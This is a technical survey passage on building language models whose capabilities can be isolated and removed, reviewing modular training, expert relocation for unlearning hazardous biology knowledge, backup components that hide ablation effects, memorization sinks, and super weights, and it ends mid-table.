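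They then divided layers into four equal clusters, without regard to what the neurons did, and trained the networks on the task with an added penalty to increase *C*. This made the clusters nearly independent but no more specialized. In an image classifier, some clusters were necessary and sufficient for recognizing a class, such as trucks, but the same was true of arbitrary clusters in a network trained without the penalty. In a version of the language model Gemma fine-tuned on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialized by type of question with or without the penalty, and the penalty made the model less accurate.

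The penalty made circuits smaller. A circuit here is what remains after an automated search removes every connection that contributes little to recognizing a particular class. Circuits in the image classifier trained without the penalty had 61.25% more parameters on average. Only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters connected different clusters, so losing those connections can't explain the difference. Training must have reorganized the circuits. An engineer would have less to inspect, but circuits for different classes could still share parts.

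The results for GPT-2 also suggest less duplication. In the ordinary model, three or four clusters could often each make the same correct prediction alone, while in the clustered model usually only one or two could. But for about 80% of the clustered model's predictions, no single cluster was enough, so the clusters still depended heavily on one another.

The penalty probably didn't produce specialists because it acts on the connections between clusters, and every cluster still trains on every example. A cluster that is slightly better at chemistry doesn't get a larger share of the chemistry examples.

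### One expert for each domain

If documents are labeled by domain, the simplest way to assign roles is to give each domain its own expert and route each document by its label, as DEMix (2022) does. The labels fix which data each expert receives, so routing can't collapse, but an expert for a small domain gets only that domain's data.

When Roland and colleagues tested DEMix on children's stories, one expert handled 44 of the 48 topics and the other four handled one each. DEMix had a compute ratio of 0.25 on general stories, compared with 0.94 for Roland and colleagues' method. It scored 0.18 on the topic it was supposed to keep and 0.26 on those it was supposed to lose, so its experts gave no useful control over individual topics.

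Roland and colleagues blame the lack of a large module that is always active. Each small expert had to learn basic English separately, from stories on one topic. The expert for general stories had plenty of data but was no bigger than the others. A developer who looked only at the removed topics might have thought DEMix was the best method in the comparison, since its ratio on those topics was just 0.30 even after fine-tuning.

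In *SpecDrop*, Wang and Lei (2026) found a smaller loss in models with 30 million parameters trained on seven domains of text, the largest about fifteen times the size of the smallest. DEMix had a perplexity of 53.3, compared with 44.8 for an ordinary model. The perplexity was 46.8 when seven equally small modules all processed every document with equal weights.

Strict division can also reduce accuracy when the domains are the same size. Wang and Lei tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 20 equally large categories. Their network had 20 branches, one per category, and received the correct category even during testing. It classified 57.7% of the images correctly, compared with 63.1% when all the branches had equal weight and 74.5% for an ordinary network. Adding a branch that was always active raised the strictly divided network's accuracy to 77.0%, so most of the loss in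 accuracy came from forcing each branch to learn general visual features by itself.

### Experts trained separately and then combined

Developers can go further and train each expert in a separate run. Wang and Lei mention two systems that do this, Branch-Train-Merge (2022) and Branch-Train-MiX (2024). Branch-Train-MiX turns separate language models into experts in one mixture-of-experts model. Separate training is convenient when different groups hold different data. It also isolates the experts well at first, because an expert can't learn from text outside its training run.

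Roland and colleagues tested a simple version on the children's stories. They trained a base model on general stories, made a copy for each restricted topic and fine-tuned all of the copy's parameters. The compute ratio was 1.03 on the retained topic, 0.87 on general stories and 0.72 on removed topics. After fine-tuning on removed topics, the ratio on those topics rose to 0.81, still below the 0.87 for filtered models. The copies learned their subjects better than the small adapters described earlier, and training them all took no more compute in total than training one ordinary model. But each set of capabilities needed its own full-sized model, so five sets required storing five times as many parameters.

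Combining the branches is harder. As mentioned earlier, adding up several adapters made every subject worse, possibly because each had been trained separately to correct the same errors. Suppose the base model's output is 0.4 too low on all technical text. A virology adapter and a nuclear physics adapter will each learn to add 0.4, so with both switched on, the output is 0.4 too high. If they had been trained together, whatever the first adapter corrected would have reduced the error left for the second.

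Separate training creates no positive feedback between components, so no branch can suppress another, but nothing discourages the branches from learning the same things. If a developer trains the combined model further on mixed data, the branches start to compete, and the original division by data no longer guarantees where the model will store new knowledge.

### Category-conditioned dropout

SpecDrop, the method that Wang and Lei introduced in August 2026, is a compromise between strict division and equal sharing. Each category has an assigned branch, but every branch processes every input:

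$$y=\frac1S\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,h_k\qquad\qquad S=p_a+(K-1)\,p_i$$

Here *h<sub>k</sub>* is the output of branch *k*, and *K* is the number of branches. The weight *p<sub>k</sub>* is *p<sub>a</sub>* for the assigned branch and a smaller number, *p<sub>i</sub>*, for the others. An earlier version switched branches on and off at random with these probabilities, so the method counts as a form of dropout. The main version uses the probabilities as fixed weights.

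On CIFAR-100, a branch's weight was 0.7 (*p<sub>a</sub>*) for images from its own category and 0.3 (*p<sub>i</sub>*) for other images. A branch's gradient is proportional to its weight, so an image from its own category produces 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much gradient in the branch as an image from another category. Wang and Lei proved this for the general ratio *p<sub>a</sub>*/*p<sub>i</sub>*, assuming that images from all categories would otherwise produce equally large gradients. They call the effect gradient concentration.

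In the one reported run, deleting a category's own branch after training reduced its accuracy 1.87 times as much as deleting another branch. So a modest, constant advantage during training was enough to create some specialization. There is no sign that the advantage compounded, since 1.87 is below the gradient ratio of 2.3, though gradients and drops in accuracy aren't directly comparable.

SpecDrop reached 79.2% accuracy, versus 63.1% for equal weights, but it must be given the correct category of each image during use. An ordinary network reached 85.2% when the researchers gave it the same information by ruling out answers from other categories. SpecDrop does add structure, since 68% of categories were most sensitive to their own branch, compared with 3% under equal weights.

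The structure is too weak for deleting a branch to remove its category cleanly. With 20 branches, *S* is 0.7 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.4, so a category's own branch supplies only 11% of the total weight. The other 19 branches supply the rest, and they all learn from that category too. The ratio of 1.87 also means that deleting a branch does more than half as much damage to other categories as to its own. Wang and Lei didn't test how quickly a network could relearn a category after losing its branch.

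The method didn't improve performance on text. In the seven-domain language model, 94% of the domains tested depended most on their own branch, but perplexity was 45.4, compared with 45.3 for the same design with equal weights. Wang and Lei think this is because passages often mix subjects, so one label per passage is a poor guide to what the model needs. A developer interested in control might accept equal performance to get more specialization, but mixed passages would also train the wrong branches on some of what the developer wants to isolate.

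### Moving knowledge into removable experts

All the designs so far have to be in place before the model learns the subject, but most developers already have a trained model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, published in October 2026, describes REX, a method for adding experts to a trained mixture-of-experts model, attempting to move hazardous knowledge into them and then deleting them. The researchers tested it on biology and cybersecurity in Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4.

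The new experts start as copies of existing ones. The researchers count how often the router chooses each existing expert on hazardous text and on general text, then copy the eight experts in each layer with the largest difference. Suppose the router chooses expert A for 60% of hazardous tokens and 58% of general ones, and expert B for 20% and 3%. Expert B is the better candidate, because the router chooses A about equally often for both kinds of text. The researchers then scale the originals down to between 30% and 70% of their former strength, because at full strength they would compete with the copies, and removing them would badly damage the model.

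The model is then trained on both kinds of text. Gradient masks let hazardous text update only the copies and the router, and general text update only the original experts and the router. At this stage, the router cannot choose a copy for general text. Attention and the other shared layers stay frozen. Because hazardous text no longer updates the original experts, their hazardous knowledge should fade as general text changes them.

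Two extra losses train the router to send hazardous text to the copies and general text elsewhere. The first depends on the average share of routing weight that goes to the copies. For Qwen3.5, the penalty on hazardous text was six times the amount by which this share fell short of 0.75, so a share of 0.5 would give a penalty of 1.5. On general text, the penalty was the amount by which the share exceeded 0.02. Even with a tiny share, a copy could take one of the eight places in the top-*k* choice, so the second loss pushes the copies' scores on general text below the score needed to qualify, with a margin of 0.1. This loss matters because the router is barred from choosing copies for general text only during this stage of training.

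On hazardous biology text, the copies' share of the weight rose from 17–27% to 65–76%, depending on the model. The researchers then deleted the copies and their router rows, and lightly cleaned up the remaining experts in three early layers with RMU, which scrambles a model's internal response to the data it is meant to forget.

They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a four-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. After the cleanup, Qwen3.5 scored 80.8% with the copies in place and 32.4% without them, a fall of 48.4 points. Before the cleanup, deleting the copies lowered the score by only 18.9 points, from 81.8% to 62.9%.

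### Why the cleanup was necessary

The table shows the effects of deletion and cleanup separately. The last three rows give scores after training on another 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, from which the researchers had removed the life-science material.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copies deleted, no cleanup | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
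| Cleanup only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Copies deleted, then cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Cleanup only, then further training | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Deletion and cleanup, then further training | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Deletion and cleanup, but copies put back for further training and deleted afterwards | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

Relocation left most of the knowledge where it was. After deletion alone, the models kept between 65% and 84% of their original score above chance. The researchers attribute this to incomplete forgetting in the original experts and to knowledge in attention and other layers that the method never changes. Many parts of the model had learned some biology during pre-training, and specialized experts held only part of it.

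The cleanup hid much of the remaining knowledge without removing it. It changed only three of Qwen3.5's 40 layers, so the later layers were the same as in the model that scored 62.9%. When the researchers put the copies back, the score returned to 80.8%, probably because hazardous tokens then mostly bypassed the scrambled experts. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the copies store the knowledge, but the score would also recover if the copies only restored access to knowledge in later layers.

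The results of further training support this second reading. When trained without the copies, Qwen3.5 went back to 63.0% and Intern-S2 to 64.6%, almost exactly their scores before the cleanup. Ordinary training on unrelated subjects had undone the cleanup but not the deletion. On Gemma 4, some of the cleanup's effect remained.

The headline comparison uses the more favourable procedure in the last row. Qwen3.5's score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the score for the best competing method, a separately tuned version of RMU, rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. The researchers suggest that the router sent any hazardous learning to the copies, which they then deleted. The copies may instead have given the model a working route around the scrambled experts, so that repairing those experts would have done little to reduce the training loss. The final score can't be used to tell these explanations apart,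 and the same is true of absorption and inoculation in gradient routing.

The sixth row of the table is more relevant to models that anyone can download. An outsider gets the model without the copies, so any further training has to happen without them. The researchers didn't fine-tune the models on hazardous text and had no comparison model that had never learned it. The results show that deletion resists ordinary training much better than RMU does, but not how well it would resist someone trying to restore the knowledge.

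### What else relocation removed

On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, Qwen3.5 fell from 82.4% to 80.1% during relocation and cleanup, then to 77.2% when the researchers deleted the copies. They report a loss of less than three points from deletion, but the whole procedure lowered the score by 5.2 points. Most of the loss was in ten biology and health subjects, where the average fell from 86.9% to 66.9%. The average for the other subjects fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. REX's removal was more durable than that of the separately tuned RMU, but it also reduced legitimate biology knowledge, while RMU left the overall score at 82.4%.

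Deleting the copies in Intern-S2 lowered its hazardous-biology score more than deleting randomly chosen experts did. Without the copies, the score fell from 79.4% to 64.3%. When the researchers kept the copies and instead deleted the same number of original experts at random, the score averaged 78.9% over five trials. Both kinds of deletion had about the same effect on MMLU. The random experts probably handled much less biology text, so a comparison with experts that handled as much as the copies would be a more demanding test.

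The researchers also left out parts of the method, again on Intern-S2 and without cleanup.

| Parts used | With copies | Copies deleted | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.4% | 64.3% | 15.1 |
| No ban on copies for general text | 80.7% | 65.9% | 14.8 |
| No routing losses | 84.0% | 70.2% | 13.8 |
| Gradient masks only | 84.2% | 68.4% | 15.8 |

The full method left the least hazardous knowledge after deletion, which the researchers present as evidence that both additions help move that knowledge into the copies. But deletion removed slightly more with gradient masks alone. The additions mainly lowered the model's score before deletion, so they seem to have made the whole model forget some biology without moving more of it into the copies. Forgetting also reduces the hazardous knowledge in a public release, but vetted users, who would get the full model, lose that knowledge too.

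### Cost, labels and the role of feedback

| Design | Labels needed | Main cost | Role of positive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned modules | None | Preventing collapse | Creates roles, or one dominant module |
| Clusterability penalty | None | Lower accuracy in some models | Not used to assign subjects |
| One expert per domain | In training and use | Weak experts, especially for small domains | None between experts |
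| Separate training runs | In training | A full model for each set, or a difficult merger | None until joint training |
| Category-conditioned dropout | In training and use | Every branch runs on every input | A fixed advantage that doesn't grow by design |
| Relocation into new experts | In training | Extra training, cleanup and loss of related knowledge | Existing specialists provide the starting point |

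Relocation needs little data compared with training a new model. For Qwen3.5, it used 164 million tokens of hazardous biology text and 109 million of general text. For cybersecurity, where much less hazardous text was available, it used only 12 million tokens in total. Deletion alone lowered the cybersecurity score by 14.4 points on Qwen3.5 but by just 1.5 on Gemma 4.

The method also relies less on self-reinforcement than you would expect from its design. In four of the six experiments, including biology on Qwen3.5, the researchers set the copies' learning rate to zero, so the copies didn't improve as the router sent them more hazardous text. They gained their lead because they were copied from experts that already handled such text, the originals became weaker, and the router changed. Feedback during pre-training had probably helped create those specialists, but it hadn't stopped the rest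 of the model from also learning biology.

A developer who is still planning a training run can avoid that problem with Roland and colleagues' arrangement, in which assigned modules share a large core that learns from only some of the restricted text. That arrangement requires labels before training begins, whereas relocation can start after a developer discovers dangerous knowledge in a finished model.

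## Hidden copies and mutual dependence after specialization

In the relocation experiments, the new experts got most of the router's weight on hazardous text, but deleting them left most of the models' biology knowledge in place. The most visibly active component isn't always the only one with the capability. The rest of the capability may be in a duplicate, which does the same job at the same time, or in a backup, which contributes little until the specialist is gone. It may also be in parameters that many components share, such as the attention layers that every token passes through.

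Suppose a network has two components, A and B, and its output is 1 when it can do a task and 0 when it can't.

| How the network stores the capability | Both on | A off | B off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each supply half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B are duplicates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B is a backup for A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A turns knowledge in a shared layer into answers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

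When two components, A and B, can each do the same job, ablating either one alone barely changes the network's performance. Only ablating both shows that the network needs at least one of them. B may be a duplicate, which is active while A is working, or a backup, which outputs almost nothing until A is removed. Ablation scores are identical in the two cases, so an experimenter has to measure B's output while A is working to tell them apart.

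In the last row, the shared layer still contains the knowledge, even though all the ablations make A look like the only component with the capability. A little fine-tuning may be enough for B to learn to use that knowledge.

### Finding duplicates and backups

Joint ablation gets expensive quickly. The small language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which makes 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three.

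In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a way to find duplicates, which they call OR gates, with less computation. They run the model on text altered to change its answer, then restore the original activity of one component at a time. Restoring either duplicate brings back the original answer, so the method finds both. It misses components that only work together, but ordinary ablation finds those, so Chen and colleagues use both methods. In GPT-2 small, the connections they classified as OR gates came almost entirely from components with the same function, which suggests these were real duplicates.

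Restoring activity shouldn't reveal a silent backup, because a backup has almost no activity to restore. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, remove the known specialist first. They then ablate each remaining component and calculate

$$\text{growth}=\text{effect with the specialist removed}-\text{effect in the intact model}$$

In the table above, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 1 when the specialist is removed, while an irrelevant component has no effect before or after. Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly silent backup and an irrelevant component can be indistinguishable when each component is measured in the intact model. With three of GPT-2 small's heads removed, their method needs two ablations for each of the other 141 heads. It can only find backups for a specialist that somebody has already identified.

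### Self-repair in language models

The best-known backups come from 2022 research on how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", and experimenters measure the difference between the model's raw scores for the two names. Three attention heads supply much of the signal for the correct name.

When Gong and colleagues removed those three heads, the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight known backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times the total damage of removing each one alone. When they removed the three main heads but held the backups' outputs at their original values, the margin fell by another 0.57, which shows that the backups had been compensating.

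The growth score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. On other sets of heads, it agreed with independent measurements of repair in eleven of twelve tests, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) described similar behaviour in whole layers. When the researchers ablated one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) then measured individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. Many heads in the later layers were partly replaceable, but removing them still caused a small, noticeable change in the output.

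### Whether backups switch on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most backup components already contribute before anything fails. It would be strange for training to produce a backup that stays idle until a failure, since a component that never contributes should get little gradient.

They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal for the answer. Ahmad and colleagues set these core neurons to a series of levels and measured the contribution *E* of other components at each one. If a component switched on after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Instead, most followed a straight line:

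$$E=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

λ is 1 when the core neurons have their normal activity, 0 when they are halfway between their values for the true and false versions of the statement, and −1 when they have the values for the opposite version. The constant "own" is the component's contribution at the halfway point, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, because it opposes the core's signal.

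A component whose own contribution is 0.5 and whose γ is −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact model. Neutralizing the core raises the component's contribution to 0.5. This looks exactly like a backup switching on, but the same rule determines its contribution in both cases.

Of the 81 components that the core neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers chose the 81 components because their output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ for other components. Lines fitted at three levels predicted two levels in between with a typical error of 9% of the component's range, but they hold only between λ = 1 and λ = −1. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the name task followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

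The work shows that setting a neuron to zero can do more than remove its signal. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false version. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement pushes the signal past its value for the false one (λ = −2). Zeroing it on the false statement strengthens the correct signal (λ = 2). Setting the neuron to 2, the midpoint, would remove the distinction in both cases.

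For someone removing a capability, it makes little difference whether another component switches on after ablation or was always counteracting the specialist. In both cases the model keeps some of its performance, so the drop in score understates the specialist's contribution.

### Less self-repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much damage self-repair hides on the name task and split the repair into three parts. First, some heads normally suppress the name the model is about to give, and they suppress it less once the signal for that name weakens. Second, other components may add more support for the correct name. Third, the model's final rescaling of its activity changes the margin. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads produced 0.97 of repair, of which 0.51 came from other components and 0.32 from weaker suppression. A third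 of the repair therefore came from weaker suppression, which did not require a second copy of the skill.

They then removed heads worth 0.5 of the margin from models of different sizes. Pythia-410M made up the whole loss and ended slightly above its original margin. Pythia-12B made up only about a quarter, and its margin fell by 0.38. The smaller model normally had much more suppression to release, about 25% of its margin compared with 5% for the larger model.

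Ablating a specialist in a larger model may therefore give a somewhat better estimate of its true contribution. But larger models still have backups. In a similar test on Pythia-12B, holding the responding heads at their original outputs increased the damage from 0.58 to 0.88. Accounting for 90% of the positive response took 34 heads in that model but only one in Pythia-1B, so backups may be harder to find in larger models. Gupta and colleagues also saw reduced repair in a second family of models, but all this evidence comes from one simple task, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards.

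### Memorized text that shares neurons with general skills

An unwanted capability is harder to remove when its neurons also serve everything else the model does than when it has duplicates or backups in separate components. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) studied this problem in *Memorization Sinks*, using text that a model had memorized word for word.

Researchers trained a model with about 344 million parameters on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 stories that appeared 128 times each. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the 100 repeated stories. They tried two methods to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the memorized text. One learns which neurons to prune, and the other estimates each neuron's contribution from gradients.

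The random strings were easier to remove. The gradient method worked very well on them but poorly on the natural stories, and both methods did more damage to the model's general performance when removing natural text. The losses on repeated and new stories also fell together, so the model didn't learn general language first and memorize afterwards. These results make sense, because a neuron that helps predict an ordinary story also helps recall a memorized one, but is much less useful for a random string.

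Ghosal and colleagues also proved a theorem about this entanglement for a two-layer linear network. With tiny steps and suitable starting weights, gradient descent ends at the solution whose combined weights have the smallest sum of squares. Splitting a change between weights keeps that sum smaller. One weight that changes by 1 adds 1 to the sum, but two weights that each change by 0.5 add only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Storing a memorized story separately from general features is like making the whole change with one weight. Under the theorem's assumptions, reusing the general features gives a smaller sum, so training doesn't end at the fully separate solution.

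The proof rules out perfect separation in a simple network, but it doesn't show how much entanglement to expect in a language model. It also assumes that the general features start with small weights. The experiment is better evidence that entanglement makes natural text hard to remove in practice.

### How strict gradient masking failed

Ghosal and colleagues tried to keep the two kinds of learning apart from the start. They divided the neurons in each layer into two groups and masked the gradients so that repeated stories updated only the memorization neurons and other stories updated only the general ones. This failed in two ways.

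The model learned general language less well than an ordinary model, even with every neuron on. The repeated stories also contain useful information about grammar and plot, and the masks kept the general neurons from learning it. The 100 repeated stories made up 12,800 of the 32,800 training examples, or 39%.

Deleting the memorization neurons then made the model worse on new stories, and this damage grew as training continued. The masks blocked gradients but left the memorization neurons active in the forward pass, so the general neurons learned to rely on their output, an effect called co-adaptation. For example, if the correct output on an ordinary story is 1 and a memorization neuron already adds 0.4, the general neuron learns to add only 0.6. After deletion the output is 0.6, whereas a network that had never seen the repeated story would have learned to produce 1.

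Ghosal and colleagues proved that such a gap appears in a simplified network. If *N* is the number of training steps since the memorization neuron last changed and γ is now the learning rate, the gap is at least proportional to

$$N\gamma(1-\gamma)^N$$

They take this to mean that co-adaptation increases with training. But the guaranteed minimum gap grows only for about the first 1/γ steps, or 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, and then shrinks. The real gap may keep growing, as the damage did in their experiment, but the proof doesn't establish that.

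### Shared neurons and protected sinks

Their own method lets most neurons learn from everything. In the story experiment, 70% of the neurons in each layer were shared, and the other 30% formed a pool of "memorization sinks". Each story's identification number determined which 30% of the pool was switched on whenever that story appeared. After training, the researchers switched off the whole pool.

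The shared neurons can also memorize a repeated story, but training on other stories partly overwrites what they learned before the story repeats. A sink is off for about 70% of the other stories, so it keeps more of what it learned. Once the sinks predict the story well, the next repetition leaves little error for the shared neurons to learn from. The changing combinations of sinks also make it harder for the shared neurons to rely on any one sink.

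With the sinks off, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model and better than one trained without the repeated stories. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to only about two-thirds of the level for a model that hadn't memorized them, so the shared neurons still held some of the memorized text.

Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens. The data was mostly general text, plus 5,000 children's stories repeated during training. At both sizes, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between loss on repeated stories and loss on new ones. On new stories, the models performed at least comparably to a model trained on each story once, and generally close to an ordinary model trained with the repetitions.

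The method depends on recognizing repeats. In the small model, it still worked when 10% of repetitions had the wrong number, but much less well at 50%. The researchers didn't test whether an attacker could extract the stories after removal. They also didn't run a relearning test, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining effect a little fine-tuning would undo.

### Whether forward masking solves the problem

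Papers on the masking methods described earlier report much cleaner separation than Ghosal and colleagues got from strict masks. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, for example, deleting the biology region worsened performance on general topics by only 5%.

One reason is forward masking. Shilov and colleagues also switched the region off during the calculation on labelled retain data. With this masking, the memorization neuron in the example above would add nothing to an ordinary story, so the general neuron would learn to produce 1 by itself. Memorization sinks similarly keep most of the pool off for any given story. Roland and colleagues' results also support this explanation, since their core came to depend on an active module only when it always trained with one.

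But forward masking only helps on text where the region is off. In the Wikipedia experiment, just 10% of the non-biology articles had retain labels. The region was on for the others, so the rest of the network could still have adapted to it on those articles. The small loss after deletion suggests that 10% was enough.

Forward masking also doesn't prevent lost learning, because the rest of the network still can't learn from labelled biology articles. The loss was probably small because those articles made up only 3.7% of the tokens, compared with 39% of examples in Ghosal and colleagues' work. The reserved region was also much smaller. Roland and colleagues dealt with lost learning by letting the core learn from some of the restricted text, but that weakens isolation.

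So forward masking addresses co-adaptation well, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. Adding it to Ghosal and colleagues' strict masks, while keeping the stories and the number of reserved neurons the same, would show how much of the improvement comes from forward masking.

### Models that adapt to random gates

Co-adaptation can also make an arbitrary division of labour work almost as well as a learned one. Aquino-Michaels tested this in attention. For each token, a small gate scores the other tokens and reduces the influence of the less relevant ones, much as a router chooses between experts.

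In a model with 31 million parameters, perplexity was 48.7 when the gates were trained together with everything else and 49.8 when they were random and never changed. Both results were worse than the 37.3 of an ordinary model without gates. The gates could learn more, however. When Aquino-Michaels froze an already trained model and trained only the gates, perplexity was 37.3, compared with 46.9 for random gates. The difference was probably small in the first experiment because the rest of the model, with about 80 times as many parameters as the gates, adapted to whichever gates it was given.

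A test on Qwen3-1.7B supports this. It varied how many of the model's 28 attention layers could change during fine-tuning.

| Layers free to adapt | Perplexity, learned gates | Perplexity, random gates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7 | 42.3 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 21.0 |
| 8 | 10.5 | 17.4 |

The random gates did better as more layers could adapt to them, while the learned gates hardly changed. These were short fine-tuning runs, so the table doesn't show whether the gap would close completely in full training.

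If a network can adapt to almost any division of labor among its components, a developer has some freedom to choose where a capability goes, which helps with control. But a consistent routing pattern is then weak evidence that a component was especially suited to its role.

Adaptation can also make the division hard to change later. Aquino-Michaels trained new gates for the ordinary model and for the one that had learned with gates, and both sets identified the important tokens fairly accurately. When the models were forced to use only the selected tokens, perplexity was 48.6 for the ordinary model and 602 for the gate-trained one, though part of that difference comes from replacing a gradual gate with an all-or-nothing one. Changing the gates randomly throughout training didn't make the model robust either, and its perplexity was 78.2 even with the gates removed. Varying the combinations,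 which worked for memorization sinks, therefore doesn't always prevent co-adaptation.

### Maps that go out of date

Fine-tuning can make even an accurate map of a capability out of date. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked which connections mattered for a task while they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The important connections shifted substantially, even for a task the model could already do well. Attention changed more than the MLP layers, which contain the ordinary neurons.

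The researchers then tested the common practice of locating the components most important for a task, here 800 of them, and training only those. On arithmetic, this worked better than training the whole model, but hardly better than training 800 random components with the same balance between attention and MLP layers. Training fewer parameters seems to have helped more than knowing which ones mattered. When they used a map of important components made after a complete fine-tuning run, the chosen components did clearly better than random ones. This isn't much use as a shortcut, because it requires the full run first, but it suggests that the original map failed because it was out of date.

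The problem may be smaller for factual knowledge. On hazardous biology questions, unlearning the located components gave an error rate of 73.6%, compared with 71.6% for random ones, and the model kept slightly more of its other knowledge. On a pattern-copying skill that relies mainly on attention, the error rates were 95.5% for located components and 95.2% for random ones. Chen and colleagues think earlier studies found localization useful because they mostly tested knowledge stored in MLP layers, which move less. The advantage on biology was only two percentage points, so it doesn't show that a map of dangerous knowledge would stay reliable through a company's full post-training.

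### Which test exposes which problem

| What may remain after a specialist's removal | Test that exposes it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Ablate the suspected duplicates together, or restore one component at a time | Larger groups that nobody thought to test |
| Backup | Remove the specialist, then measure how much the effect of ablating each other component grows | A response spread thinly over many components |
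| Knowledge in shared parameters | Fine-tune the model and compare its relearning speed with that of a model that never had the knowledge | Where the knowledge is |
| Dependence on the removed part | Test unrelated skills before and after removal, alongside a model that never saw the target data | Skills that the tests don't cover |
| Function that has moved | Repeat the ablations after the last stage of training, with random components for comparison | Changes from any later fine-tuning |

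A search for backups can also find none. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the connections that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things, removed them all and repeated the search. The second search found no strong, compact replacement in any of the models. This is evidence against a second specialist of the same kind, but the researchers point out that their search would have missed a backup that depends on a much larger set of connections or appears only with different data.

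## Functions that come to rest on very few components

A network can also have too little backup. If a broad function depends on very few neurons, weights or experts, damage to those few can stop the whole model from working. An experimenter can measure this concentration by removing the *m* most important components and comparing the result with removing *m* components at random:

$$\text{concentration}=\bar S_{\text{random}}-S_{\text{top}}$$

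Here *S*<sub>top</sub> is the score without the most important components, and $\bar S_{\text{random}}$ is the average score over several random removals. The invented networks below all score 80% when intact.

| Network | Two most important experts removed | Two random experts removed | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with 100 experts | 30% | 79% | 49 points |
| B, with 100 experts | 77% | 79% | 2 points |
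| C, with 4 experts | 30% | 36% | 6 points |

Networks A and C both fall to 30%, but only A depends on a few particular parts. C has lost half its experts, and losing almost any two would have done similar damage.

### Super experts

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found very high concentration in four models. They searched the early layers where extreme values first build up for "super experts", defined as experts whose largest output was in the top 0.5% for the model and more than a tenth of the maximum. They then skipped these experts whenever the router chose them.

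| Model and tests | Super experts | Intact | Super experts removed | Random experts removed | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, standard | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2% | 55.0% | 70.4% | 15.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, standard | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3% | 43.9% | 60.3% | 16.4 points |
| Mixtral-8x7B, standard | 1 of 256 | 67.8% | 49.4% | 67.8% | 18.4 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4% | 4.0% | 69.3% | 65.3 points |
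| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6% | 1.8% | 75.5% | 73.7 points |

Removing random experts from the same layers also made almost no difference. Extreme outputs alone don't make an expert critical. Some experts in the last layer have them too, but removing three of those from Qwen3 raised its perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71, while removing the super experts raised it to 59.86.

The two Qwen3 rows involve the same three experts, so the concentration depends heavily on the test. Most of the standard tests only compare the model's scores for a few fixed answers, while the reasoning tests require it to write out a solution. Without its super experts, Qwen3 usually repeated itself until it reached the length limit. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose only from 3.3 to 5.2, but small errors probably build up over a long answer.

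The comparison for DeepSeek-R1 is also somewhat unfair because five of its ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token, while most randomly chosen experts process only a small fraction. Comparing them with experts that process as many tokens would show how much of the damage comes from the number of tokens alone.

### Single weights in dense models

Dense models can depend on a component as small as a single weight. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting one weight in Llama-7B to zero lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 35.1% and raised perplexity from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other large weights, some of them larger, lowered accuracy only to 69.2%. Most of the models examined had no more than three such "super weights".

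In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test on five models, using locations that Yu and colleagues had published. Guessing would score 25% on the science questions.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
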